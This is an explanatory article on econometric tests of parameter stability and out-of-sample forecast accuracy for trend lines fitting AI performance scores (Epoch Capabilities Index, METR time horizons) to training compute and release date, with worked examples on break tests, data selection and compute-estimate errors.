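# Parameter stability tests and out-of-sample forecast accuracy for trends in training compute and AI performance

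## Fitted trends, stable parameters and accurate forecasts

Forecasters often predict AI progress by fitting a straight line to past models' scores, plotted against training compute or release date, and extending it to future models. Economists have long forecast inflation and stock returns this way, and they use two kinds of test to check the fitted line. A parameter stability test checks for evidence that the line's intercept or slope changed within the data. An out-of-sample test measures how far a line fitted only to the earlier data misses the scores of later models.

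If a line closely fits the scores of past leading models and passes a stability test, its forecast of next year's models deserves some extra trust, but less than one might expect. A line can pass because there are too few data to reveal a change, and a line that leaves out a small change can still forecast better than one that allows for it.

### Compute, the frontier and two measures of performance

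Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) groups models by training compute, from about 10^23 to above 10^26 FLOP, a range of several thousandfold. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale for compute, where each unit is a tenfold increase.

A frontier model is one that scored higher at its release than every earlier model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists well over a hundred releases in its September 2026 data, but only 18 of them, counting from GPT-4 in March 2023, set an overall record by its scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that the best score at a given level of compute tends to rise with the number of models that developers train there, even if the typical model gets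 no better. A trend line fitted to record scores therefore reflects both better methods and more attempts. To address this, the paper fits a high quantile of the scores, a level that most models fall below, instead of the single best score.

Most of the examples below use two measures of performance. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected result on a benchmark follows an S-curve in capability minus difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. The estimate doesn't use release date or compute, so a straight-line rise in ECI against either is not built into the method. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between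 scores are meaningful, and the scores of old models can change when new results are added.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, created the time horizon measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the probability of success as σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-curve that turns any number into a probability. Forecasters plot the logarithm of the horizon because steady doubling then becomes a straight line.

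The horizon scale is itself uneven, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Even if models improved at a steady rate, their horizons could grow quickly and then more slowly, and a stability test might detect that change. METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its tasks. It published an update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update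 adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

### Three lines and how they connect

The line of performance on compute is the log-linear fit:

y = a + b·log10(C) + e

Here y is a model's score, C is its training compute in FLOP, and e is the error, the difference between the model's actual score and the line's value. The slope b is the number of points the fitted score rises with each tenfold increase in compute. The intercept a is the fitted score of a model trained with a single operation, which is of no practical interest. Replacing log10(C) with log10(C) − 25 makes the intercept the fitted score of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and changes nothing else. If the intercept rises while the slope stays the same, developers get more performance from any given amount of compute. Ho and colleagues represent better algorithms this way.

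On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a predecessor of ECI, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Across all models with a compute estimate, they found a slope of 0.22 per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 0.51 per tenfold increase (0.22 × 2.303). Ten times the training compute is therefore associated with a gain of about half the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

That slope shows only an association with compute, because later models also tend to have better algorithms and the slope reflects some of both. Within three families of Llama models, each of which used the same algorithms and data for every size, the average slope was 0.168, or 0.39 per tenfold increase in compute. That is a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Each family had only four models, and the three slopes ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

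A trend fitted to performance against date has a slope in points per year and needs no compute figures, so it can be used when developers do not publish them. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier for models that reason at length before answering has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending its line to 1 January 2027 gives about 170.

The line of log compute on date tracks how fast developers scale up, in tenfold steps per year, and it ties the other two together. If the score depends on compute with slope b, and log compute grows by g steps a year, then the score rises by b × g a year through compute alone. Any yearly rise in the intercept a comes on top:

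slope on date = b × g + yearly rise in a

In Ho and colleagues' central estimates, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms would have added about 0.30 of that with compute held fixed. The remaining 0.25 came from compute. Since each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units, this implies about 0.65 tenfold increases a year, or compute growing about 4.5 times annually. The division is rough, because their range for the algorithmic part ran from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

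A performance trend fitted against date can therefore bend even when compute grows at a steady rate. This may be happening at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review of the company's internal data, which found that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in development, though with considerable uncertainty. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

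### What counts as a break

A structural break is a change in the intercept or slope of a relation at some point in the sample. If only the intercept changes, the line jumps and then runs parallel to its old course. If the slope changes without a jump, the break is a hinge. The line can also jump and change slope at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a break of this kind among its candidate trends, with one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a change of slope, a 90% acceleration that it dates to April 2024.

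If a forecaster misses a five-point jump in the trend, later forecasts will be about five points too low at any distance, as long as the slope is right. If the forecaster misses a change in slope, the error grows with every month of the forecast. Scatter around the line differs from both, because individual models can land several points above or below the line even when its parameters are perfectly stable.

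### Where forecast errors come from

In-sample fit, which is how closely a line matches the data used to fit it, tends to be better for more complicated trends. Two separate lines, one for each side of a supposed break, can never fit the same data worse than a single line, because both can be set equal to that line. They can still give worse out-of-sample forecasts, which concern AI models that were not used in the fitting.

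The forecast origin is the date on which a forecast is made, and the fit may not use any later data. In an example from Ho and colleagues with an origin at the start of September 2024, a line fitted to the frontier up to then slightly underestimated the following year's models. They deliberately chose an origin close to the worst possible, since the first reasoning models appeared just afterwards. A stability test run on the same day could not have given any warning, because the data did not yet include reasoning models.

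In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, a survey for economists, Rossi (2021) scores forecasts by imitating what a forecaster could have done in real time. This means estimating a model on the data up to a given date (the origin), predicting a later value, and subtracting the forecast from the outcome. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the average of these squared errors. For example, errors of 1, −2 and 3 points give an MSFE of (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. Its square root, about 2.2 points, is in the same units as the score.

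The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + estimation variance + noise

Bias is the average error the forecaster would make over many repetitions of the exercise, each with fresh scatter in the scores. A line that ignores a break is usually biased. Estimation variance is how much the fitted line would vary between those repetitions, and it is large when there are few data points or the forecast extends far beyond them. Noise is the scatter of the new model's score around the true line, which no choice of trend removes.

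A made-up series illustrates the trade-off. One frontier model appears each quarter for three years. The true trend rises 8 points a year for the first two years and 10 points a year after that, and scores scatter around it independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The forecaster wants to predict the score half a year after the last release. The full-sample forecast extends a line fitted to all twelve models. The post-break forecast extends a line fitted to the last four, which generously assumes that the forecaster knows when the trend changed.

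For a straight line through n points, the estimation variance at date t₀ is

σ² × [1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²]

where σ is now the standard deviation of the scatter and t̄ is the average date of the points. With time in quarters, the bracket comes to 0.48 for the twelve models and 2.70 for the four. Multiplying by 1.5² gives the variances in the table. Its last two rows repeat the exercise with a larger break, from 8 points a year to 12.

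| Trend after two years | Forecast | Bias² | Estimation variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | Full-sample | 1.97 | 1.07 | 2.25 | 5.29 |
| 10 points a year | Post-break | 0 | 6.08 | 2.25 | 8.33 |
| 12 points a year | Full-sample | 7.88 | 1.07 | 2.25 | 11.20 |
| 12 points a year | Post-break | 0 | 6.08 | 2.25 | 8.33 |

With the smaller break, the full-sample line has the wrong current slope and its forecast is 1.4 points too low on average, but it still forecasts better than the post-break line. The post-break forecast is right on average, but the line is fitted to only four observations and is so imprecise that its expected squared error is more than 50% larger. Discarding the early data improves expected accuracy only with the larger break.

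### Two questions that forecasters confuse

Parameter stability tests check whether a trend's parameters changed in the past. In the made-up series, they changed in both cases, and with enough data a good test would detect the change each time. Choosing the line that will best predict the next models is a question about future errors, and in these cases the best choice depended on the size of the break, the scatter and the number of models since the break. Rossi goes further and argues that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change.

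Research on AI trends includes both parameter stability tests and comparisons of forecast accuracy, and the word "acceleration" sometimes appears in both. To detect acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit a line with a single breakpoint and compare the slopes on either side, which addresses whether the trend's parameters changed. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to data up to successive cutoffs and ranked them by their errors on later data, mainly over the next six months. That ranking is direct evidence about which curve to extend, but the top-ranked curve may not be the true shape of progress. Accounting for a real break may also fail to improve forecasts if too few AI models have appeared since the break to estimate the new slope reliably.

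## Setting up the regression of performance on training compute

A break test and a forecast comparison both start from a fitted line. To fit it, the forecaster has to pick a scale for performance, decide which models to include, find compute figures for them and order the data. Each choice can produce a break that has nothing to do with AI progress, or hide a real one. Even with good data, a line fitted to compute alone can look stable for years and then fail when compute growth changes.

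### The outcome scale

A straight line fits raw benchmark scores poorly because they cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Suppose the best models score 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark in six successive years. The yearly gains are 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points, so a stability test might find an acceleration followed by a slowdown. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers, turns the same scores into roughly −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which form a straight line. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) fits S-curves to benchmark scores because the scores are bounded.

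The logit can also be misleading near 0% and 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. If 3% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, scores will stall near 97%, and progress on the logit scale will appear to slow even if models are still improving.

ECI does not depend on any single benchmark, so its trend can continue after one saturates. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, but a straight trend stays straight when they change. A nonlinear rescaling, however, can create or remove a kink. For example, if ECI rises 6 points a year and then 14, shrinking every 14 points above the kink to 6 would remove it without changing any model's rank.

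Capability has no natural unit, so how straight a trend in capability scores looks depends partly on the scale. This is the main objection to treating kinks in those scores as facts about AI. For ECI, the spacing between scores depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape. The objection matters less for forecasting ECI itself, since the scale is then part of the question, than for claiming that AI progress in general has sped up, where it matters much more.

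Whether a trend looks stable can depend heavily on the scale used to measure performance, as time horizons show. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score (R² of 0.85). If the score rises steadily, the horizon therefore doubles at regular intervals, and a straight line fitted to the horizon in minutes would seem to break repeatedly.

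A trend is more credible when several measures show it, but the measures can share a bias. Epoch AI found an acceleration in ECI, in METR's log horizon and in an index of mathematics benchmarks. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. A fourth index, built from the unusual machine-learning problems in WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The mix of benchmarks also affects individual models' scores. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index, 170 on its mathematics version and 164 on its software engineering version. The six-point gap between the mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate.

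### Which models count

Epoch AI prepared the data for its acceleration study in four ways: record-setting models only; the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score available on each day; and a daily series with straight lines drawn between records. The last version guards against mistaking a burst of releases for faster progress. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held in all four.

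The estimated size of a break can still depend heavily on which models are included. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, five models set overall records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and a line fitted to them rises about 2.3 points a year. Epoch AI's own line for non-reasoning models runs to February 2025 and rises 6 points a year, but five of its ten models scored below a reasoning model that had already been released. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data going back to December 2021, found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024, though Epoch AI warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The later rate of 14 or 15 points a year is about six times the first of these estimates, a little more than twice the second and slightly less than twice the third.

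The lowest of these slopes depends mostly on GPT-4, which came out almost a year before the next record. The 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the early slope is poorly determined whatever the other four models scored.

Small revisions can also change which models count as records. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.29 points and o3-pro beat o3 by 0.45, while Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 0.93 points between an earlier Epoch AI edition and the September one. In November 2026 Epoch AI announced a move to a Bayesian method for the index, which may shift scores again. A forecaster should save the edition used for the fit and account for revisions when scoring later forecasts.

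When compute is on the horizontal axis, the frontier is defined by compute rather than release date. Pimpale and colleagues put a model on the frontier if no model with less compute scored higher. A 2026 model can therefore displace a 2023 model by scoring higher with less compute, whereas later releases never remove a model from a frontier defined by date. Anyone simulating a past forecast has to rebuild the compute frontier using only the models that existed at the time.

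### Compute figures and their errors

When developers don't publish a model's training compute, researchers estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide describes the hardware method, which multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed actually achieved and the length of the run. For example, a hypothetical run using 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of peak for 100 days would take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the run actually used twice as many chips and lasted 50% longer, this estimate would be too low by a factor of three.

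Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels an estimate "Confident" if it should be accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30. Epoch AI's *Changelog* defines these labels in terms of 90% confidence intervals. A "Likely" estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore has a range of 10^25 to 10^27, which covers almost three years of scaling at recent growth rates.

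Random errors in compute flatten the fitted line, because they spread the points sideways without moving them up or down. In a large sample,

fitted slope ≈ true slope × V/(V + U)

where V is the variance of true log compute and U is the variance of the errors in it. Suppose true compute grows fivefold a year for three years, the true slope is 20 points per tenfold increase, and a test compares the first 18 months with the last 18. If the early figures are all "Confident" and the later ones all "Likely", the fitted slope will average about 10 in the first half and 4 in the second. The test could find a large break even though only the quality of the data had changed.

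This worry is realistic because developers now disclose less about training compute. Pimpale and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that training compute was no longer public for most frontier models, so they based their forecasts on release date. Some estimates do exist for later models. Epoch AI names Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. It also judges that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had usually scaled up about a hundredfold per generation. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the largest estimate to date in Epoch AI's database for each month up to August 2026 and warns that recent and undisclosed values may change. The chart shows the largest training run, which may not have produced the best model.

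The four models that set ECI records between January and August 2026 were all closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. If the forecaster drops such models for lack of compute data, the later sample will be mostly models whose developers publish more, and many of these trail the leaders. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, about five points below Claude Fable 5's score in June. A regression fitted to closed leaders in the early years and open followers in the later ones may show a break only because the sample changed. The direction of the break is hard to predict, because followers may also need less compute for a given score.

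If the forecaster fills in undisclosed compute figures by assuming that each model followed the usual growth in compute, each figure is only the model's release date in other units. The regression then cannot detect a slowdown in compute, because the forecaster has already assumed there was none. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These totals can limit the forecaster's guesses but do not show how much compute went into any one model.

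### Ordering by date or by compute

A stability test compares earlier observations with later ones, so the observations must be ordered. Sorting by release date tests whether the relation changed over time, for example when developers adopted a new training method. Sorting by compute tests whether the slope changes with scale, as it would if returns to compute were diminishing. When compute rises steadily over time, the two orders mostly agree, and a break found in one will usually appear in the other.

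GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scores 137.6 on ECI. GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute but scores 150. When models are sorted by compute, GPT-4.5 comes last, so performance seems to drop at the top of the range. In a test, this could look like diminishing returns, but better training methods are the likelier explanation. Grok 4 raises the same problem. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

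Pimpale and colleagues compared release date and compute as predictors, using 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted each relation to earlier releases and measured its errors on later frontier models. When they predicted a summary score built from several benchmarks and converted it to benchmark results, the typical error was 8.2 percentage points with date and 10.5 with log compute. With user ratings from the website Chatbot Arena as the summary, the errors were 9.5 and 19.7. Compute did slightly better when they predicted benchmark results directly, with an error of 11.9 against 12.5 for date. The small differences mean little because there were few frontier models to score, but date did at least as well as one would expect from a variable that captures both compute and algorithms.

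Firms use compute months before they release a model, so a regression that measures compute by a company's spending in a given period needs to account for the lag. Epoch AI matches research spending to the models released one quarter later. A forecaster who ignores the lag could date a break to the wrong quarter.

### When the slope absorbs omitted progress

Suppose performance follows

y = α + β·log10(C) + γ·t

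where t is time in years, β is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute at a fixed date, and γ is the yearly rise in the intercept, mainly from better algorithms. Suppose also that log compute has grown steadily by g tenfold steps a year, so that log10(C) = c₀ + g·t. Solving for t and substituting gives

y = (α − γ·c₀/g) + (β + γ/g)·log10(C)

A regression on log compute alone therefore has a slope of β + γ/g. As long as compute's growth rate g stays constant, the line is straight, its parameters are stable and its forecasts are good. But the regression attributes all algorithmic progress to compute, so the slope changes when g changes.

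If, for example, performance rises 15 points a year, compute grows fivefold a year (0.70 tenfold steps) and half of the gain comes from compute, then γ is 7.5 points a year, β is 7.5/0.70, or about 10.7 points per tenfold increase, and the fitted slope is about 21.5. The table shows the effect of a later change in compute growth when β and γ stay the same.

| New compute growth | Gain predicted by the old line (points a year) | Gain under the assumed process (points a year) | New slope on compute (points per tenfold increase) |
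|---|---|---|---|
| 25x a year (doubled in logs) | 30 | 22.5 | 16.1 |
| 5x a year (unchanged) | 15 | 15 | 21.5 |
| 2.24x a year (halved in logs) | 7.5 | 11.25 | 32.2 |

If compute growth halves, the old regression line on compute underpredicts performance by another 3.75 points each year. Progress over time slows from 15 to 11.25 points a year, but the slope against compute rises by half, as if each tenfold increase in compute had become more productive. A forecaster who looks only at the regression on compute could mistake the slowdown for an acceleration.

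Compute growth could plausibly slow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of about 4 to 5 a year. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew at that rate, g would fall from 0.70 to 0.40. Developers can delay this slowdown by giving a larger share of their chips to one run, but not indefinitely.

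The example's even split between compute and algorithms is close to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. At the low end of their range, algorithms supply about a fifth of the yearly gain, and halving compute growth in the example would reduce that gain to 8.9 points. At the high end, algorithms supply about nine-tenths, and the gain would still be 14.3 points. The compute-only line predicts 7.5 points in either case, so its prediction would be too low by 1.4 to 6.8 points a year.

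Adding date to the regression helps only if compute has deviated from its own time trend, because otherwise many combinations of β and γ fit equally well. If date explains 95% of the variation in log compute, the standard error of β is about 4.5 times as large as it would be if the two were unrelated. A close fit also doesn't show which variable matters. Pimpale and colleagues got an R² above 0.91 for both of their summary scores, whether they used compute or date as the predictor.

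Ho and colleagues estimated slopes within Llama families, which avoids this problem, but the slopes are so uncertain that the resulting estimates of algorithmic progress ranged from no reduction to a 50-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given capability. They also had to assume that the slope, β, stays the same as algorithms improve. If new methods work better at large scale, β changes too, and a break in the fit would reflect a real change in the slope.

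### If algorithmic progress depends on compute

The example holds γ fixed when compute growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) proposes a model in which γ would fall, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute.

In their model, METR's time horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A measures how far better algorithms multiply its effect. With slightly different symbols from theirs, algorithms improve according to

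dA/dt = k·A^(1−θ)·E^λ

where E is the compute spent on experiments and k is a constant. A positive θ means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k·E^λ/A^θ. If E grows steadily, this rate settles where A^θ grows as fast as E^λ, and algorithms then improve at λ/θ times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues say that at recent growth rates the settling takes months. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute, then

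growth of horizon = η × (1 + λ/θ) × growth of research compute

where η is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in training compute. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the log horizon.

In the earlier example, this means that halving compute growth cuts γ from 7.5 to 3.75. Progress drops to 7.5 points a year, as the compute-only line predicted, and the slope stays at 21.5. The line still overstates the effect of compute through training alone, but its forecast is right because algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version in which both researchers and experiments contribute. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%, which would leave 8.25 points a year in the example.

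A test of one part of the model used two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Horizons for most of the 30 data points were inferred from benchmark scores. With a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope of log horizon on log compute explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. Adjusting for the fact that some models had trained on more data than was efficient for their size raised this to 94.9%. The estimate of η was 0.454, so ten times the training compute goes with a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

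The test supports a straight line in logs over about four orders of magnitude. It provides little evidence about whether algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does, because a model with independent algorithmic progress predicts the same straight line within a family. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not single out their model, and they call the evidence limited. They also found signs that the slope declines at high compute, and a curve that allowed for this fitted somewhat better, with an R² of 0.972.

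The derivation also assumes that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024, which is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality unless research compute also sped up. The recent speed-up at Anthropic, which METR did not attribute to compute, also fits the model poorly. The model explicitly excludes the case where AI labour drives algorithmic progress without more compute.

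The disagreement matters for long forecasts. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues forecast a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. With the declining slope, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two. They estimate that better algorithms multiply the effect of training compute by about 3.5 each year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 37. Because this interval is so wide, the value of γ is still largely uncertain, and so is the danger of a compute-only fit.

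### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Many compute figures cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and let them generate long chains of reasoning before they reply. Pimpale and colleagues left out the compute used for this later training and for producing answers, and warned that their forecasts might therefore be too low.

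DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.1 on ECI. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025 and built on the same pre-trained base, scores 139.7. If compute is measured by pre-training alone, the two models have the same value on the horizontal axis, even though their scores differ by 6.6 points.

Inference compute also affects which models set records. Five of the thirteen reasoning models on Epoch AI's record list are OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more compute per answer. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points above GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points above GPT-5.5. The intervals around these scores are wide, but a growing gap would steepen the record trend even if training compute did not change. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity, so developers could use much more inference compute.

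In the regression, γ includes the effects of both inputs if they grow steadily with time. When developers began expanding them quickly in 2024, γ would have risen, raising the slope on pre-training compute even if β never changed. Epoch AI cautions that reinforcement learning, inference compute and reasoning text all increased within a few months of each other, so the data cannot separate their effects.

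Part of that growth may be temporary. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds only 9% to the total. Once it uses half as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase makes the total four times as large. Total training compute would therefore be the better variable for the regression, but outsiders usually know neither the pre-training compute nor the reinforcement learning compute of closed models.

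## Testing whether the parameters changed

A stability test compares a single line through the scores with a line that can change at some date, to see whether the second fits better by more than chance would produce. The result depends heavily on whether the forecaster chose that date before looking at the scores.

### A break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow's F test applies when the forecaster picks the date for reasons unrelated to the scores. An example is September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The null hypothesis is that the intercept and slope are the same before and after that date. The forecaster fits one line to all n models, then a separate line to each side, and computes

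F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/2] / [RSS₂/(n − 4)]

RSS is the residual sum of squares, the total of the squared gaps between the scores and the fitted line. RSS₁ comes from the single line and RSS₂ from the two lines together. The 2 is the number of extra parameters the second line adds, and the 4 is the total number of parameters in the two lines.

Suppose fitting one line to 12 models gives an RSS of 30, and fitting two lines gives a combined RSS of 14. Then F is (16/2)/(14/8), or about 4.6. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance throughout, F exceeds 4.5 in 5% of samples without a break. The forecaster would narrowly reject stability at the usual 5% level.

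A large F can come from a jump, a change of slope or both. A forecaster who expects a hinge can test for it more efficiently by adding a single term to the line:

y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ) + e

Here τ is the date of the hinge and d is the change in slope after it. The null hypothesis is d = 0. This version needs one extra parameter instead of two, so it detects a true hinge more often. If the line jumped, the hinge version will describe the change badly.

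### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows in advance when the parameters might have changed. The sup-F test computes Chow's F at every allowed date and keeps the largest value. Its null hypothesis is that the parameters did not change at any of those dates. The test is best at detecting a single lasting change, but a gradual acceleration can also produce a large value. A rejection therefore doesn't show that anything special happened on the date with the largest F.

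Searching for the break date raises the critical value because each extra date tested is another chance of a false alarm. With 12 models and at least three on each side of the break, there are seven possible dates. Seven independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 30% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but well above 5%.

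The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out critical values for large samples. For a line's two parameters and a search over the middle 70% of the sample, the 5% critical value is about 5.9, compared with 3.0 for a date fixed in advance. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) gives an example with seven parameters, using a version of the statistic that is not divided by the number of parameters. In that example, a value of 27 has a p-value of 0.008 after a search, but the p-value would have been about 0.0003 if the researcher had fixed the date in advance.

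A forecaster who picks the date where the points on a chart seem to bend and then runs Chow's test has also searched for a break date, though informally, so the higher critical value applies there too.

The date with the largest F is the estimate of when the change happened, but it can be far off when the change is small. Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, report that in many cases the most widely used confidence intervals for break dates contain the true date much less often than they should. They prefer the method in Eo and Morley (2015), *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, which keeps every date that a likelihood ratio test does not reject. In practice, these are the dates that fit nearly as well as the best one. The resulting set can have gaps, for example when two separate months are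 both plausible but the months between them are not.

### Recursive residuals and CUSUM

The CUSUM test needs no break date at all. It uses recursive residuals, which are the errors of a forecaster who refits the line after every release and predicts only the next model. Early predictions are less certain than later ones, so the forecaster divides each error by

√[1 + 1/m + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

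where m is the number of earlier models, t is the new model's date and t̄ is the average of the earlier dates tᵢ. CUSUM is the running total of these scaled errors, divided by their estimated standard deviation.

If the parameters are constant, the errors have no systematic sign and the total wanders around zero. After r of n models, the total should stay within

±0.948 × [√(n − 2) + 2(r − 2)/√(n − 2)]

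and it leaves these limits in about 5% of stable samples. If the trend speeds up, the old line keeps underpredicting, the errors are mostly positive and the total climbs.

CUSUM is useful for watching a trend as new models arrive, but it rarely detects a recent change in a short series. In the earlier made-up series of twelve quarterly models, where the rate rises from 8 to 10 points a year after two years, the total ends at 1.8 on average, well below the limit of 9.0. Even if the rate doubles to 16, the average total is only about 7.1. Chance scatter would sometimes push the total over the limit, but the test would usually miss the change.

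A related test adds up the squares of the recursive residuals. It detects changes in the size of the errors, which CUSUM can miss because positive and negative errors cancel.

### Several breaks, and selection by BIC

A single-break test can miss a speed-up followed by a slowdown, because the lines fitted before and after any one date may differ little. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method allows for several breaks and, for each number of breaks, finds the dates that give the lowest total RSS. The forecaster can then choose the number of breaks by adding one at a time. At each step, the null hypothesis is that the breaks found so far are enough, and the test statistic is the largest F from splitting any existing segment in two. The forecaster stops when the next split is not significant.

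Frontier AI data can rarely support more than one break. With 17 models and at least three per segment, there are 12 ways to place one break and 45 ways to place two. Fitting a line to a segment of three models leaves only one degree of freedom, so nearly any three scores will look like a trend.

Another approach is to choose the number of breaks with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

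where k is the number of estimated parameters, including break dates. The forecaster prefers the trend with the lowest BIC. With 17 models, each extra parameter must reduce the first term by more than 2.8 to be worthwhile. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges only 2 per parameter, so it accepts breaks more readily.

Neither criterion has a fixed rate of false alarms. Both also penalize a search for the break date too little if the date counts as only one ordinary parameter, and some econometricians count it as three.

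### What goes wrong with 10 to 25 models

A search needs several models on each side of every candidate date, since a line through two points has no residuals. Requiring at least three on each side leaves five candidate dates in a sample of 10 models and 20 in a sample of 25. This requirement also makes a change in the last two releases impossible to find, although recent changes matter most to a forecaster. In simulations by McCracken, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, tests for a change in the intercept near the start or end of a sample sometimes needed large samples to have a reasonable chance of detecting it.

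Power, the probability of detecting a break that exists, is low even when the break is in the middle of a short series. In the twelve-model example, Chow's test with the correct date detects a rise from 8 to 10 points a year only 10% of the time, a rise to 12 points 25% of the time, and a doubling to 16 about 77% of the time. The hinge version detects the two smaller changes somewhat more often, 13% and 37% of the time. All of these rates would be lower if the forecaster also had to search for the date.

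Another problem is that the usual formula treats record scores as independent, and they are not. A model that scores 4 points above a trend of 8 points a year will hold the record for about six months unless another model is also unusually good. The next record therefore tends to be above the trend too, and a run of such scores can look like a break.

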